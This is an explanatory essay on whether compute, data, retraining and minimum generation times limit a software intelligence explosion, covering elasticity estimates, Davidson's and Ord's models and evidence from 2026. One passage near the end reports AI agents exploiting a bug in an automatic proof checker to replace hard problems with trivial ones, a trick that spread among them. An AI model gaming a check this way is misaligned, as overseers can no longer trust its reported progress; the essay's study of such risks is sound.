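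Ege Erdil and Matthew Barnett made this argument for Epoch AI in early 2025. They cited a study of American manufacturing that found an elasticity of 0.7 between labour and capital, which corresponds to a ρ of about −0.4. They argued that a value like that would end a software explosion before efficiency improved tenfold, but said they knew of no good estimate for AI research itself.

The economist Charles Jones, whose law of ideas underlies most of these models, has studied the same problem under the name "weak links". If a product depends on many tasks and no task can stand in for another, the worst-performed task largely determines the result. If one tenth of the work still takes as long as before, even perfect automation of the rest makes the whole at most ten times faster. In AI research, that tenth might be the time spent waiting for experiments to finish.

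### Acceleration ends well before the cap

Davidson wasn't sure how Erdil and Barnett had arrived at less than a tenfold improvement, but the formula gives a similar figure. When software becomes twice as efficient, the same chips provide twice as much AI labour. With compute fixed, 1% more labour adds less than 1% to research effort. If the weights are equal, it adds s%, where

s = L^ρ/(1 + L^ρ)

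Progress accelerates only while r·s is above one, where r is the returns to software research when compute and labour grow together. At today's labour s is one half, and if ρ is negative, it falls as labour grows. Setting r·s to one gives the amount of labour at which acceleration ends:

L = (r − 1)^(1/|ρ|)

Eth and Davidson estimated r at 1 to 4 for recent research, then halved it to allow for fixed chips. Halving is right if ρ is zero, because s then stays at one half. Without the halving, Davidson and Houlden's median r of 1.2 becomes 2.4. If r is 2.4 and ρ is −0.4, acceleration ends once labour has grown 2.3-fold. If r is 4, it ends once labour has grown 16-fold, so Erdil and Barnett's figure is reasonable for research that resembles manufacturing. If ρ is −0.2, acceleration ends after labour grows 5-fold when r is 2.4, and 243-fold when r is 4.

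These numbers are small compared with the labour that automation would supply. Davidson and Houlden imagined replacing each human researcher with 30 AIs thinking 30 times as fast, which is 900 times the labour. At ρ = −0.2, that much labour takes the company past the point where acceleration ends, even if r is 4. Software progress would jump to a much higher speed and then slow down.

If compute stayed fixed, research effort would level off and Jones's law would reduce to dA/dt ∝ A^(1−β). The excess exponent δ would then be −β, so each doubling would take longer than the last. If the company kept adding chips, research effort would eventually rise in proportion to them, and software would settle into exponential growth, doubling r times whenever compute doubled. The supply of chips would then set the pace instead of the AIs' own improvement, which would be a regime change of the kind Sornette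 describes.

### Four companies, two opposite answers

Manufacturing is a poor guide to AI research, so in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Whitfill and Wu (2025) tried to measure σ at AI companies. They gathered data on staff, wages and computing at OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024. Because some of these companies are young, the data cover only 27 company-years.

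Their method relies on how companies respond to prices. When compute gets cheaper relative to staff, a company buys more of it per employee, and the size of the response reveals the elasticity:

ln(K/H) = σ·ln(w/c) + constant

Here H is the number of employees, w is the average wage and c is the price of a unit of compute. If σ is 2, halving the price of compute leads a company to buy four times as much compute per employee, so it spends a larger share of its budget on it. If σ is 0.5, the company buys only 1.4 times as much, and compute's share of the budget falls. Whitfill and Wu estimated σ at 2.58, with a standard error of 0.34. Any value above one means labour can replace compute without limit, so there would be no cap.

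Whitfill and Wu then tried a version that assumes researchers need experiments close in size to the largest models, since small ones may not show how a method will behave at full scale. They replaced compute with the number of such experiments a company could run, which is its research compute divided by the compute it uses for training. They estimated σ at −0.10, with a standard error of 0.18. A negative elasticity is impossible in the model, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. At zero, extra researchers add nothing unless the number of experiments rises too.

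The two versions disagree because one measures what the companies bought in units of compute and the other in near-frontier experiments. Over the decade, the companies shifted their budgets from staff towards compute. A unit of compute was getting much cheaper, so by the first measure they appear to have been switching to the cheaper option. But models grew so fast that the price of a near-frontier experiment rose faster than wages. By the second measure, the companies were shifting their budgets towards something that was getting more expensive, as buyers do when they can't replace it with something else.

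The data can't show which version is right. Whitfill and Wu had one report of how OpenAI divided its compute in 2024, and assumed that every company in every year used a third as much for research as for training. This assumption fixes the number of near-frontier experiments, and they warn that it could make the second estimate badly wrong. It also puts training compute on both sides of the equation, so the σ of −0.10 shows only that headcount hardly changed with relative prices once the regression accounts for training compute. In the second version's favour, they note that if the first equation were correct, adding training compute to it shouldn't have changed σ.

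They show that if σ is below one, software growth can explode only if ideas get easier to find as software improves. In that case, a fixed team of humans could set off the explosion without AI, which they consider fairly implausible.

### Dividing the returns by three

Compute can stop the acceleration even if there is no cap. A November 2025 article in Epoch AI's *AI software progress* collection set ρ to zero and estimated labour's share of research effort. OpenAI spent about $700 million on salaries and $1 billion on research compute in 2024, so compute made up 59% of the total. Counting only research staff, but including their equity and a broader set of research costs, raises compute's share to about 75%. Epoch AI's central estimate was two thirds. If spending reflects what each input contributes, labour accounts for only a third, and r with fixed chips is a third of its usual value.

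To estimate the usual value of r, Epoch AI compared OpenAI's inputs from late 2022 to 2025 with the progress of language models. Compute spending grew about 3.7-fold a year and staff 2.3-fold, for a combined 3.2-fold yearly rise in research effort. Software efficiency grew about threefold a year. These rates put r at about 0.96. Holding chips fixed divides it by three, to 0.32. Epoch AI's other estimates, based on counts of published papers, are above one, but the same division brings them all below one.

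The threefold figure for software progress may be too low. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, published in February 2026, gives a best guess of tenfold a year, with an 80% range of 2 to 50. Putting tenfold into the same calculation gives an r of 2.0, or 0.67 with chips fixed. Fiftyfold gives 1.1 with chips fixed. So the result holds for the best guess but not for the top of the range.

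The conclusion also depends on the spending shares. These measure each input's contribution only if markets are competitive and companies divide their budgets well, and a company might buy extra chips for other reasons, such as keeping them from a rival. With r = 2.4, Eth and Davidson's share of one half gives a product of 1.2, while Epoch AI's share of one third gives 0.8, which leads to the opposite conclusion.

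Epoch AI proposed experiments to narrow the range. A company could randomly assign compute budgets to groups of researchers and count the useful innovations each group produces. It could also test whether methods that work in small training runs work in large ones, and vary algorithms and data separately to learn which drives progress. These experiments would provide far better evidence than factory statistics or the budgets of four companies, although testing a method at the largest scale takes as much compute as training a leading model.

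### Davidson's reasons for a higher cap

Davidson thinks estimates from other industries are weak evidence about AI research. Economists usually measure ρ where the ratio of labour to capital varies about twofold, while an intelligence explosion would change it by factors of thousands or millions. They also measure the effect of adding workers, not of making them cleverer or faster. Eli Lifland and Daniel Kokotajlo surveyed eight AI researchers, whose median guess was that AI progress would be six times as fast if every researcher at a company were as good as its best. That speed-up is slightly above the cap for ρ = −0.4, and it requires no superhuman ability.

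Labour and capital replace each other more easily over longer periods. Davidson cites Jones's explanation for this, so Jones's work supports both sides. A factory that adds workers but no machines gains little at first, but in time its owners find ways of working that suit the new mix. AI researchers who think very fast might reorganise their work in days or weeks. They could run smaller experiments, stop failing ones early and make every program more efficient. Davidson argues that only one of these routes has to succeed, so progress may depend more on the most successful route than on the least successful.

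From these arguments, he estimates that ρ is between −0.2 and 0. He chose this range partly to avoid values of ρ that would cap the speed-up in progress below 10 times, which he finds implausible, or below 30 times, which he finds somewhat implausible. He based these judgments on conversations with AI researchers about what they could do with abundant labour. This is a reasonable way to form a guess, but a critic who thinks progress could only ever be ten times faster has no reason to accept it.

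His most important reply is that research needs experiments rather than compute as such. If software becomes twice as efficient, the same chips can run twice as many experiments on models of a given ability. Labour and experiments then grow together, and neither limits the other. This reverses the earlier result. With ρ = −0.2, r = 2.4, 900 times as much labour, and software that had been doubling every three months, progress slows from the first day if the number of experiments is fixed, but the equations reach infinity in 22 days if experiments multiply as software improves. Training runs take too long for anything like that to happen, but the result depends heavily on which input is scarce.

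A sceptic can answer, as in Whitfill and Wu's second version, that only experiments near the size of the largest models count. Davidson replies that the largest training runs have grown much faster than the world's supply of compute, so the number of such experiments the world can run has been falling for ten years, yet progress hasn't slowed.

### Algorithms that need scale

Algorithmic progress may have kept up because compute kept growing, in which case it would slow if compute stopped growing. Some innovations save much more compute in large models than in small ones. Epoch AI describes an experiment that compared the transformer, the design behind today's language models, with the older LSTM. The transformer was 6.3 times as efficient in training runs of 10^15 operations and 26 times as efficient at 3 × 10^16. Extending the trend to 10^23 operations and adding later improvements gives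 a total gain of more than 20,000-fold. Most of that gain comes from two innovations, the transformer itself and a better balance between the size of a model and the amount of data it learns from. The apparently steady flow of discoveries might therefore be a few old ones that save more compute as companies build larger models.

The extrapolation covers at least five orders of magnitude, so the total is very uncertain. But if much of the past gain came from scaling up, estimates of r are too high for a period when compute is fixed. In September 2026, Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won’t prevent an intelligence explosion* suggested that progress might be half as fast at constant training compute, which would halve r and could "very plausibly" block an explosion.

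By late November Davidson was less worried. In *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* (2026), he argues that the bias is small if companies measure progress over short periods, during which training runs don't grow much. In his example, which uses invented numbers, a company's 2026 algorithms are about three times as efficient as its 2025 algorithms at the 2026 scale, and 2.5 times as efficient at the 2025 scale. Because r compares growth rates, correcting for this difference lowers it by about a fifth, enough to take an r of 1.2 to just below one. Davidson asks companies to publish the measurements, which they could make with models they already have.

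The cap formula also suggests why automating new tasks fast enough can overcome bottlenecks in the economic model by Davidson and colleagues. If α is the share of work that AI can't speed up, halving it from 0.5 to 0.25 raises the cap at ρ = −0.4 from 5.7 to 32. This is little help to a company with a fixed stock of chips, because automating office work doesn't create more compute. It matters more once AI can also design chips and run the factories that make them.

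In 2025, Davidson himself gave only a 10% to 40% chance that training efficiency would improve at least 100,000-fold in under a year without more hardware.

### Running out of things to learn from

AI systems also need data, and data may already explain much of the progress that researchers credit to algorithms. Millidge (2025), in *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress*, argues that few purely algorithmic changes of recent years had a large effect, and that better data had a much larger effect than most of them. Companies once trained models on nearly raw web pages, but they now filter the pages heavily and add text written by other AIs or by paid experts.

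*Pretraining progress is mostly data*, a study on the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel's site, ran the kind of experiment that Epoch AI had called for. It trained small models on combinations of published model designs and public text collections, one of each from every year between 2019 and 2025, and tested the models on ten fairly easy benchmarks. Switching from the 2019 text to the 2025 text increased compute efficiency 12-fold, while switching from the 2019 design to the 2025 design increased it 3.7-fold.

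The result may not carry over to the largest models, which have room to learn from poor text as well as good. Better designs also made it possible to train very large models, which a test on small ones can't show. The text collections were mostly different selections from the same scrape of the web, so this source of progress will run out. But Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research noted that choosing better text is work that AI researchers could automate easily, by training models on different selections and keeping whichever works best.

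Much of the newer data comes from training environments, which are artificial tasks with automatic scoring. Transformer's *A data bottleneck could slow the superintelligence race* quotes Peter McIntyre, whose company builds these environments for leading AI developers, warning that going too fast would "just produce slop". Designing environments that teach a model to resist malicious instructions takes specialists in attacking AI systems, and there are very few good ones to hire.

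So far, companies have improved their data by extracting what skilled people already know. Once AI is better than the best experts, it will have to create better examples than any that exist. Forethought thinks this is possible, because checking an answer is often easier than finding it, and because an AI can think for a long time to produce one good example for its successor to learn from. AI will also have to master its own inventions, which won't come with the millions of articles and programs that taught it about the transformer. Davidson expects both problems to slow an explosion, but he'd be surprised if they more than doubled its length.

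He also argues that they wouldn't stop it from accelerating, because they make each step harder by about the same amount. The equation for hyperbolic growth, dx/dt = k·x^(1+δ), supports this, since halving k doubles the time to the singularity but leaves δ unchanged. But the argument works only if the added difficulty stays constant. If every generation needs more effort than the last to produce good enough data, the difficulty grows with x and lowers δ, perhaps below zero. Creating data by thinking for longer also uses compute, so a shortage of data can lead to a shortage of chips. Transformer cites guesses that companies already spend about 20% of their compute on generating data.

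Data from the physical world would take even longer to collect. Tom Reed, a former researcher at the policy institute GovAI, told Transformer that much of what AI research requires exists only in people's heads or in studies that nobody has run. Even if every employee of the chipmaker TSMC wore a camera and explained their work, Reed would expect months of recording, a failed first attempt and further delays, which together could lengthen an explosion by several years. Forethought is more optimistic, estimating that if 1,000 people in each job recorded their work for four months, AI would have about 300 years of experience of each job to learn from. That would be enough for a system that learns as efficiently as a person, and Davidson expects a software explosion to produce such a system.

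Both views could be right about different stages. AI companies have their own research staff and computers, so a lack of outside data is a weak obstacle to automating software research but a stronger one to automating chip factories, which the companies would need to escape the limit on compute. Patel, whom Transformer quotes as a sceptic on data, has since changed sides. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, Patel (2026) expects AI to match the best human experts in every field by 2030.

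### Evidence from 2026

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (December 2026) that algorithmic progress had contributed most to the growth of AI abilities in recent years. Anthropic trained most of its 2026 models, including some that were the most capable yet, with fewer than 10^26 operations, and outsiders had usually overestimated the figure. This counts against the idea that software progress comes mainly from ever larger training runs. It also eases the bottleneck in Whitfill and Wu's second version, because a company whose research compute grows faster than its training runs can do more experiments near full scale.

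But Kaplan also called compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research. The two statements are compatible because finding better algorithms can require enormous numbers of chips even if a company doesn't train much larger models.

AI research is already speeding up. AP (2026) reported that Anthropic was developing AI about twice as fast as a year earlier, a finding from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, and METR says much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations.

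A doubling of speed can't show whether there is a cap. With compute fixed, doubling speed would take 4 times the labour if ρ is 0, 4.5 times if ρ is −0.2 and 5.2 times if ρ is −0.4. An outsider couldn't tell these cases apart, and Anthropic's compute wasn't fixed. The doubling does make an elasticity of zero hard to believe, unless extra chips explain all of the doubling.

The world's supply of compute is still growing quickly. According to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*, the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, doubling every nine months. That is slower than in 2023. If compute became the limit on research and kept growing at this rate, software efficiency would grow 2.5-fold a year with r = 1 and ninefold with r = 2.4, which is close to Epoch AI's best guess for software progress today. Software progress limited by compute could therefore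 continue at about its present pace for as long as compute keeps growing this fast.

Some people who expect an explosion want to slow it by restricting compute. In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, Larsen and Dean (2026) propose that companies limit the share of their compute that goes to making AI more capable. They estimate that a 15% limit from January 2027 would delay an explosion by a year. In their example, the company starts at 64%, so the limit cuts the compute for this work to about a quarter of its previous level. Their estimate implies that compute matters a great deal, but it doesn't imply that a shortage would prevent the explosion.

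### Would a capped speed-up still be extreme?

The cap of 32 applies to research effort, and ideas keep getting harder to find, so software would not keep improving at anything near 32 times its usual speed. If it did improve 32 times as fast for a whole year, it would pass even the highest ceiling that Davidson and Houlden considered.

The table shows progress in the first year after automation, measured in years of ordinary AI progress. The figures are based on Davidson and Houlden's starting point of 900 times the labour and their rule that eight software doublings equal one year of ordinary progress. They also rest on the assumptions that compute stays fixed, extra researchers don't duplicate one another's work, and software has no ceiling.

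| ρ | Cap on research effort | First year's progress if r = 2.4 | First year's progress if r = 4 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| −0.4 | 5.7 times | 0.9 years | 1.1 years |
| −0.2 | 32 times | 1.4 years | 2.1 years |
| −0.1 | 1,024 times | 2.3 years | 4.0 years |
| 0 | none | infinite after 53 days | infinite after 18 days |

With ρ = −0.2 and r = 2.4, software at first improves ten times as fast as it did under human researchers. This rate halves within seven weeks and returns to the human pace by the end of the year. By then software is about 2,000 times as efficient, but this amounts to less than a year and a half of ordinary progress because the company has added no chips. At ρ = −0.4, the company would have done slightly better with its human researchers and the usual supply of new chips.

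A cap of 32 would probably prevent three years of progress from happening in one, which Davidson and Houlden gave a 60% chance. This counts against Davidson's view that compute limits would hardly matter early on if ρ is between −0.2 and 0. The speeds at the two ends of that range already differ threefold when labour has grown a thousandfold, and where ρ falls within the range determines whether the result is a brief surge or an explosion.

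The calculation counts only extra labour, so AIs that were also much better than people at choosing experiments would make more progress than the table shows. If more efficient software allows more useful experiments, the cap also rises and may never limit progress. Even without either of these effects, the company would have the equivalent of 900 researchers for every one it employed before. It could assign them to mathematics, programming or other problems that need much less compute for experiments, where their effect could be extreme even after AI progress had stopped accelerating.

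## A minimum time for each round of improvement

The models of AI self-improvement also leave out the time each round takes, which more chips can't fully make up for. In Jones's equation, an improvement speeds up research as soon as someone discovers it, but in practice a company has to train the improved AI, test it and put it to work before it can help build the next one. Ord argued in August 2026 that this delay rules out a singularity unless it shrinks towards zero fast enough.

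Even the howl of feedback between a microphone and a loudspeaker builds up in rounds. If the two are 30 metres apart, sound takes about a tenth of a second to travel between them, so the volume rises in steps of that length. These steps are so short that a smooth equation is accurate enough for most purposes. A round of AI improvement can last for months, so treating it as instantaneous is much riskier.

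### Ord's theorem

Ord calls the length of a round the generation time, a term from the study of epidemics and nuclear chain reactions. Let T_n be the length of the nth round and G_n the amount by which it raises capability. Ord's theorem is that capability has a singularity if and only if both of these conditions hold:

T_1 + T_2 + T_3 + ... has a finite total

G_1 + G_2 + G_3 + ... grows without limit

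If the round times have no finite total, only finitely many rounds can end before any given date. Each adds a finite amount, so capability is still finite on that date. If the gains have a finite total, capability can never rise by more than that total, however many rounds there are. If the round times have a finite total and the gains do not, infinitely many rounds end before a definite date, and capability passes every finite level by then.

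Any minimum round time breaks the first condition, and no gain per round can make up for it. Suppose every round lasts three months and adds the square of the current capability. Applied continuously, this rule would produce a hyperbola. Applied in rounds, it takes capability from 2 to 6, 42, 1,806, about 3.3 million, and then about 10 trillion after 15 months. This growth is roughly double exponential and has no singularity.

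Ord sharpens the contrast with two imaginary loops. In the first, the nth round takes 1/n years, say, and multiplies capability A by 2^A. This loop has no singularity, because its round times (1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + ...) add up without limit. In the second, the nth round takes 1/n^1.01 years and adds only 1/n to A, but the loop reaches a singularity after about 101 years because its round times have a finite total.

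But if both loops start at 1, the first reaches a number with 620 digits after four rounds, or about two years, while the second has only reached 3.1. The theorem classifies loops by their behavior over infinitely many rounds, which can be very different from their behavior in the first few.

### What a one-month minimum does

In the series where AI researchers run on the computers they improve, successive doublings take 2 years, 1 year, half a year and so on, with a singularity at year 4. If no doubling can take less than a month, the first five go as before and end about six weeks before year 4. The sixth would have taken three weeks but now takes a month, as does every doubling after it.

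At year 4, when the original series reaches infinity, capability is only 64 times its starting level. By the end of year 5 it has doubled 18 times and grown about 260,000-fold, and by the end of year 6 it has grown about a billionfold. The table shows the same calculation for other minimum times.

| Shortest possible round | Rounds reach this minimum | Growth by the end of year 5 |
| --- | --- | --- |
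| 1 year | year 2 | 16-fold |
| 3 months | year 3.5 | 512-fold |
| 1 month | year 3.9 | 260,000-fold |
| 1 week | year 3.97 | 10^18-fold |
| none | never | infinite at year 4 |

None of the first four rows has a singularity, but they describe very different futures. In the 80,000 Hours podcast interview *Where AGI timelines go wrong*, Ord said that whether an exponential doubles in a week or a decade makes a big difference, and that theory often gives little indication of which it will be.

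If the rounds shorten quickly, the singular date can still show roughly when the acceleration will end. In the table, the rounds stop shortening before year 4 by no more than twice the minimum round length. With a one-month minimum, they would stop shortening about ten months before the singular date if each round were 10% shorter than the last, and about a hundred months before it if each were 1% shorter.

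These calculations assume that each round doubles capability. If the gains per round keep growing, the doubling time can shrink towards zero while the rounds stay the same length, as in the squaring example. Ord therefore warns against treating a falling doubling time as a sign of an approaching singularity.

### Which limit leads to which regime

A minimum round time is one of several limits that could end hyperbolic growth, and each leads to a different kind of growth afterwards.

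| Limit | What follows |
| --- | --- |
| Ceiling on capability | Plateau |
| Minimum round time, same percentage gain each round | Exponential growth, faster than before |
| Minimum round time, same absolute gain each round | Straight line |
| Minimum round time, rising percentage gains | Faster-than-exponential growth without a singularity |
| Cap on the absolute pace of progress | Straight line |

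Ord suggests several possible ceilings. Even a perfect reasoner would need experiments to learn about the world, and couldn't predict every chaotic system. Silicon chips or neural networks might reach limits far below what physics allows, and an AI might become too complex to improve further. An intelligence explosion could therefore stop well short of perfect intelligence, and different explosions could stop at different levels.

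Ord thinks the second row of the table is quite plausible, and he adds a ceiling on capability, which gives four phases. AI first improves exponentially at the pace of human research. As AI takes over the work, the rounds get shorter and growth becomes faster than exponential. Once the rounds can't get any shorter, growth is exponential again, but at a much higher rate. Finally, capability levels off as it nears the ceiling.

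The middle stage of this sequence occurs only if the rounds reach their minimum length long before the ceiling starts to slow progress. In Davidson and Houlden's median run, returns to research fall from the start, so growth peaks early and never becomes a steady, fast exponential.

### How long a round takes

The length of a round depends on what the AI is improving. An AI can rewrite its scaffold, the software that gives a model tools and organises its work, in seconds. Pretraining, in which a model acquires most of its general abilities from huge amounts of data, takes months. Ord's slowest example is the decades-long development of a successor to extreme ultraviolet lithography, the process used to print the most advanced chips.

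The fastest loops may not achieve much on their own. An AI that keeps redesigning its scaffold without changing the underlying model will probably run out of useful changes quickly. Ord expects the same of other very short loops, because each covers only a small part of what makes an AI good at research.

In March 2025, training a leading model took about three months, and one to two years passed between major releases. Fine-tuning, the training that follows pretraining, was much shorter but already growing. Genewein and colleagues report that this later training has since begun to use as much computing power as pretraining, or more. A quick round of fine-tuning may therefore no longer be enough to produce a leading model. Ord suggests requiring AI companies to report their generation times, especially for pretraining and for the later stage in which models practise automatically scored tasks.

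The three-month length of a training run is partly a business decision. In their Forethought report, Eth and Davidson point out that companies choose the length by weighing the value of finishing early against costs such as the price of computing power. During an explosion, a model could be out of date before its training finished, so companies would have a strong reason to choose shorter runs.

Other delays would be harder to shorten. Genewein and colleagues point out that researchers who think at superhuman speed still have to run experiments and wait for the results. Chemical reactions and chip manufacturing also take a certain time. By one estimate they cite, keeping chips improving at their historical rate takes about 18 times as many researchers as it did in the 1970s. An AI company could add that many artificial researchers in hours by moving computing power from other work, but this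 wouldn't make a factory run 18 times faster.

Testing also takes time, and it may get harder as AI improves. *What Improves, Who Drives It* (2026), a survey of research on self-improving AI, lists rising validation costs among the possible limits on acceleration and notes that a larger gain in one generation doesn't necessarily shorten the next.

Genewein and colleagues describe a study in which AI agents had to prove increasingly hard mathematical conjectures. One agent found a bug in the automatic proof checker that let it replace a problem with a trivial one, and the trick spread quickly through the group. A self-improvement loop with a faulty test could likewise show a large gain every few hours without real progress. The time needed for reliable testing could therefore set the minimum length of a round even after training becomes fast, though Genewein and colleagues leave open whether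 better automated tests could keep up.

### Retraining from scratch

In a rough research note, Forethought's *Will the Need to Retrain AI Models from Scratch Block a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), Davidson concluded that retraining would slow such an explosion but wouldn't stop it from accelerating.

His first argument divides each round into two steps, improving the software and training a new AI with it. At his median estimate, software has to double about five times before software research goes twice as fast. For the whole round to take half as long, training must also take half as long. The company can achieve this by using one more doubling of training efficiency to train an equally capable model with half the computing power, instead of a better model with the same amount. The pace of progress therefore doubles after six software doublings instead of five, and the acceleration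 takes about 20% longer.

Retraining lowers the excess exponent δ from 1/5 to 1/6. If the pace would otherwise double with every software doubling, δ falls from 1 to 1/2, so retraining matters most in the fastest scenarios. In this analysis, retraining never brings δ to zero, but it keeps δ below 1 because one doubling always goes towards shorter training.

The result depends on training runs getting shorter without limit. At the median estimate, software would have to improve about 700-fold to cut training from three months to one, and about 500 billion-fold to cut it to a day. If training can't take less than a month, rounds stop speeding up in this way after fewer than ten software doublings. If the minimum is a day, they can keep speeding up for about 39.

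Davidson's second argument uses a simple simulation in which software initially doubles about every month, roughly ten times as fast as in early 2025. The company spends half its training compute on finding better algorithms and half on continually training its AI. The table shows how many months the simulated AI takes to reach infinity.

| Software doublings needed to double the pace | No retraining | First training run took 100 days | First training run took 30 days |
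| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 4.3 | 8 | 27 | 16 |
| 3 | 5 | 16 | 10 |
| 1.5 | 1.3 | 4.6 | 3.2 |

(The last row also starts with software doubling about every two weeks.) Retraining makes the explosion take two to three and a half times as long, a much larger delay than the 20% in the first argument. Davidson explains that in the first argument, companies shorten their training runs gradually as progress speeds up, while the simulation starts with long runs and fast research. The larger delay is therefore more realistic if full automation comes suddenly.

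The simulation still reaches infinity because its AI learns continuously and can use each gain immediately. If the company had to finish a training run of some minimum length before using the new model, Ord's theorem would rule out the singularity. The simulation is therefore better evidence about the size of the delay than about how the acceleration ends.

Eth and Davidson also describe ways around the delay. A company could improve prompts and scaffolds, fine-tune existing models, or find ways to modify parts of a model without retraining it. They expect long training runs to delay an explosion rather than prevent it, but they call this an open question because the alternatives might not produce enough progress to sustain an explosion.

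### Many loops at once

A company can start a new round of improvement before finishing the last one. While one model trains, researchers can design its successor and AI agents can improve the tools everyone uses. With enough projects at different stages, improvements would arrive almost continuously, which seems to justify the smooth equations.

Overlapping projects smooth the curve, but they don't shorten the delay before one improvement can contribute to the next. If every improvement takes three months to affect research, only four rounds that each build on the one before can fit in a year, even if thousands of other improvements arrive in the meantime. Human births overlap in the same way, with several babies born every second, but each new generation still takes decades.

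*The Singularity Has a Distribution* (Li, Gao et al., 2026) proves a version of this for a model in which progress is continuous but its feedback arrives after a fixed delay. Any delay, however short, prevents a singularity. During the first delay, the only AIs doing research are those developed before it began, so they can make only finite progress. The same is true of each later delay.

Growth in this model can still be extremely fast. If r is above 1, the number of software doublings achieved so far eventually grows by a factor of r during each delay. With r = 1.2 and a three-month delay, that number roughly doubles every year, so software efficiency grows double-exponentially.

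The objection is stronger if one of the loops has practically no delay. A fast loop that could keep accelerating by itself would produce a singularity no matter how slow the others were. Ord replies that fast loops run out of improvements unless the slower ones also advance. That seems likely for scaffolds, but it is a judgement about how AI research works and doesn't follow from the theorem.

Smooth equations also work well while the quantity changes little during one round. For most of history, world population took centuries to double, much longer than a human generation, so Kremer could treat its growth as continuous. In Davidson and Houlden's median simulation, software at first doubles every 11 days, or about eight times during a three-month training run. Their equations can describe such growth only if most improvements reach the AI researchers without a full training run, or if training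 has become much faster by then.

### Can anyone see the limit coming?

In the one-month example, someone looking back from late in year 4 would see rounds of two years, one year, six months and three months. Those figures would fit a singularity at year 4 perfectly and give no sign of the one-month minimum. A longer record might not help, because after a hundred rounds the round times in Ord's two imaginary loops differ by less than 5%, although only one of the loops has a singularity.

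Ord's warning that a finite record can't reveal a singularity therefore applies to rounds as well. He recommends looking at how returns to research are changing, and at how quickly and how far companies can shorten their generation times. Examining generation times is a more practical test than fitting a curve, because engineers can investigate what keeps a training run or a chip test from being shorter.

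Even detecting the acceleration could take a long time. Li and colleagues derive a formula for how many improvements an observer needs to see to distinguish it from steady growth. If each improvement doubles software efficiency and the observer accepts a 5% chance of mistaking either for the other, the formula gives about 8 doublings for δ = 0.39, their illustrative value. For δ = 0.05, the starting value in Davidson and Houlden's median run, it gives about 30 doublings, or a billionfold improvement, but acceleration in that run ends after 15 doublings.

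Real observers would probably need more evidence than this, because the formula assumes they already know the starting pace and the strength of the acceleration.

### Dangerous speed without a singularity

Ord told 80,000 Hours that he thinks an intelligence explosion is unlikely but credible. He expects AI research to need major breakthroughs that faster programming and simple automated experiments might not provide. But he thinks even a plain tenfold speed-up would bring many of the same dangers.

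His main reason is that AI would probably speed up work on new capabilities more than work on safety or society's ability to respond. Each new model would also be a bigger jump from the last, so people would have fewer chances to learn from the harm done by moderately powerful systems. If the leading company sped up tenfold before its rivals, a six-month lead could become equal to five years of progress at the old pace, which could give that company a decisive advantage.

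*Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) finds a similar effect in a model where AI progress becomes harder as capability rises. Even when the feedback is too weak to sustain itself, AI reaches human-level and superhuman ability sooner than it would without feedback. Stronger feedback can greatly shorten the time between those two levels and still die out as progress gets harder. A modest change in when human-level AI arrives can therefore come with a much larger change in how long people have to prepare for superhuman AI.
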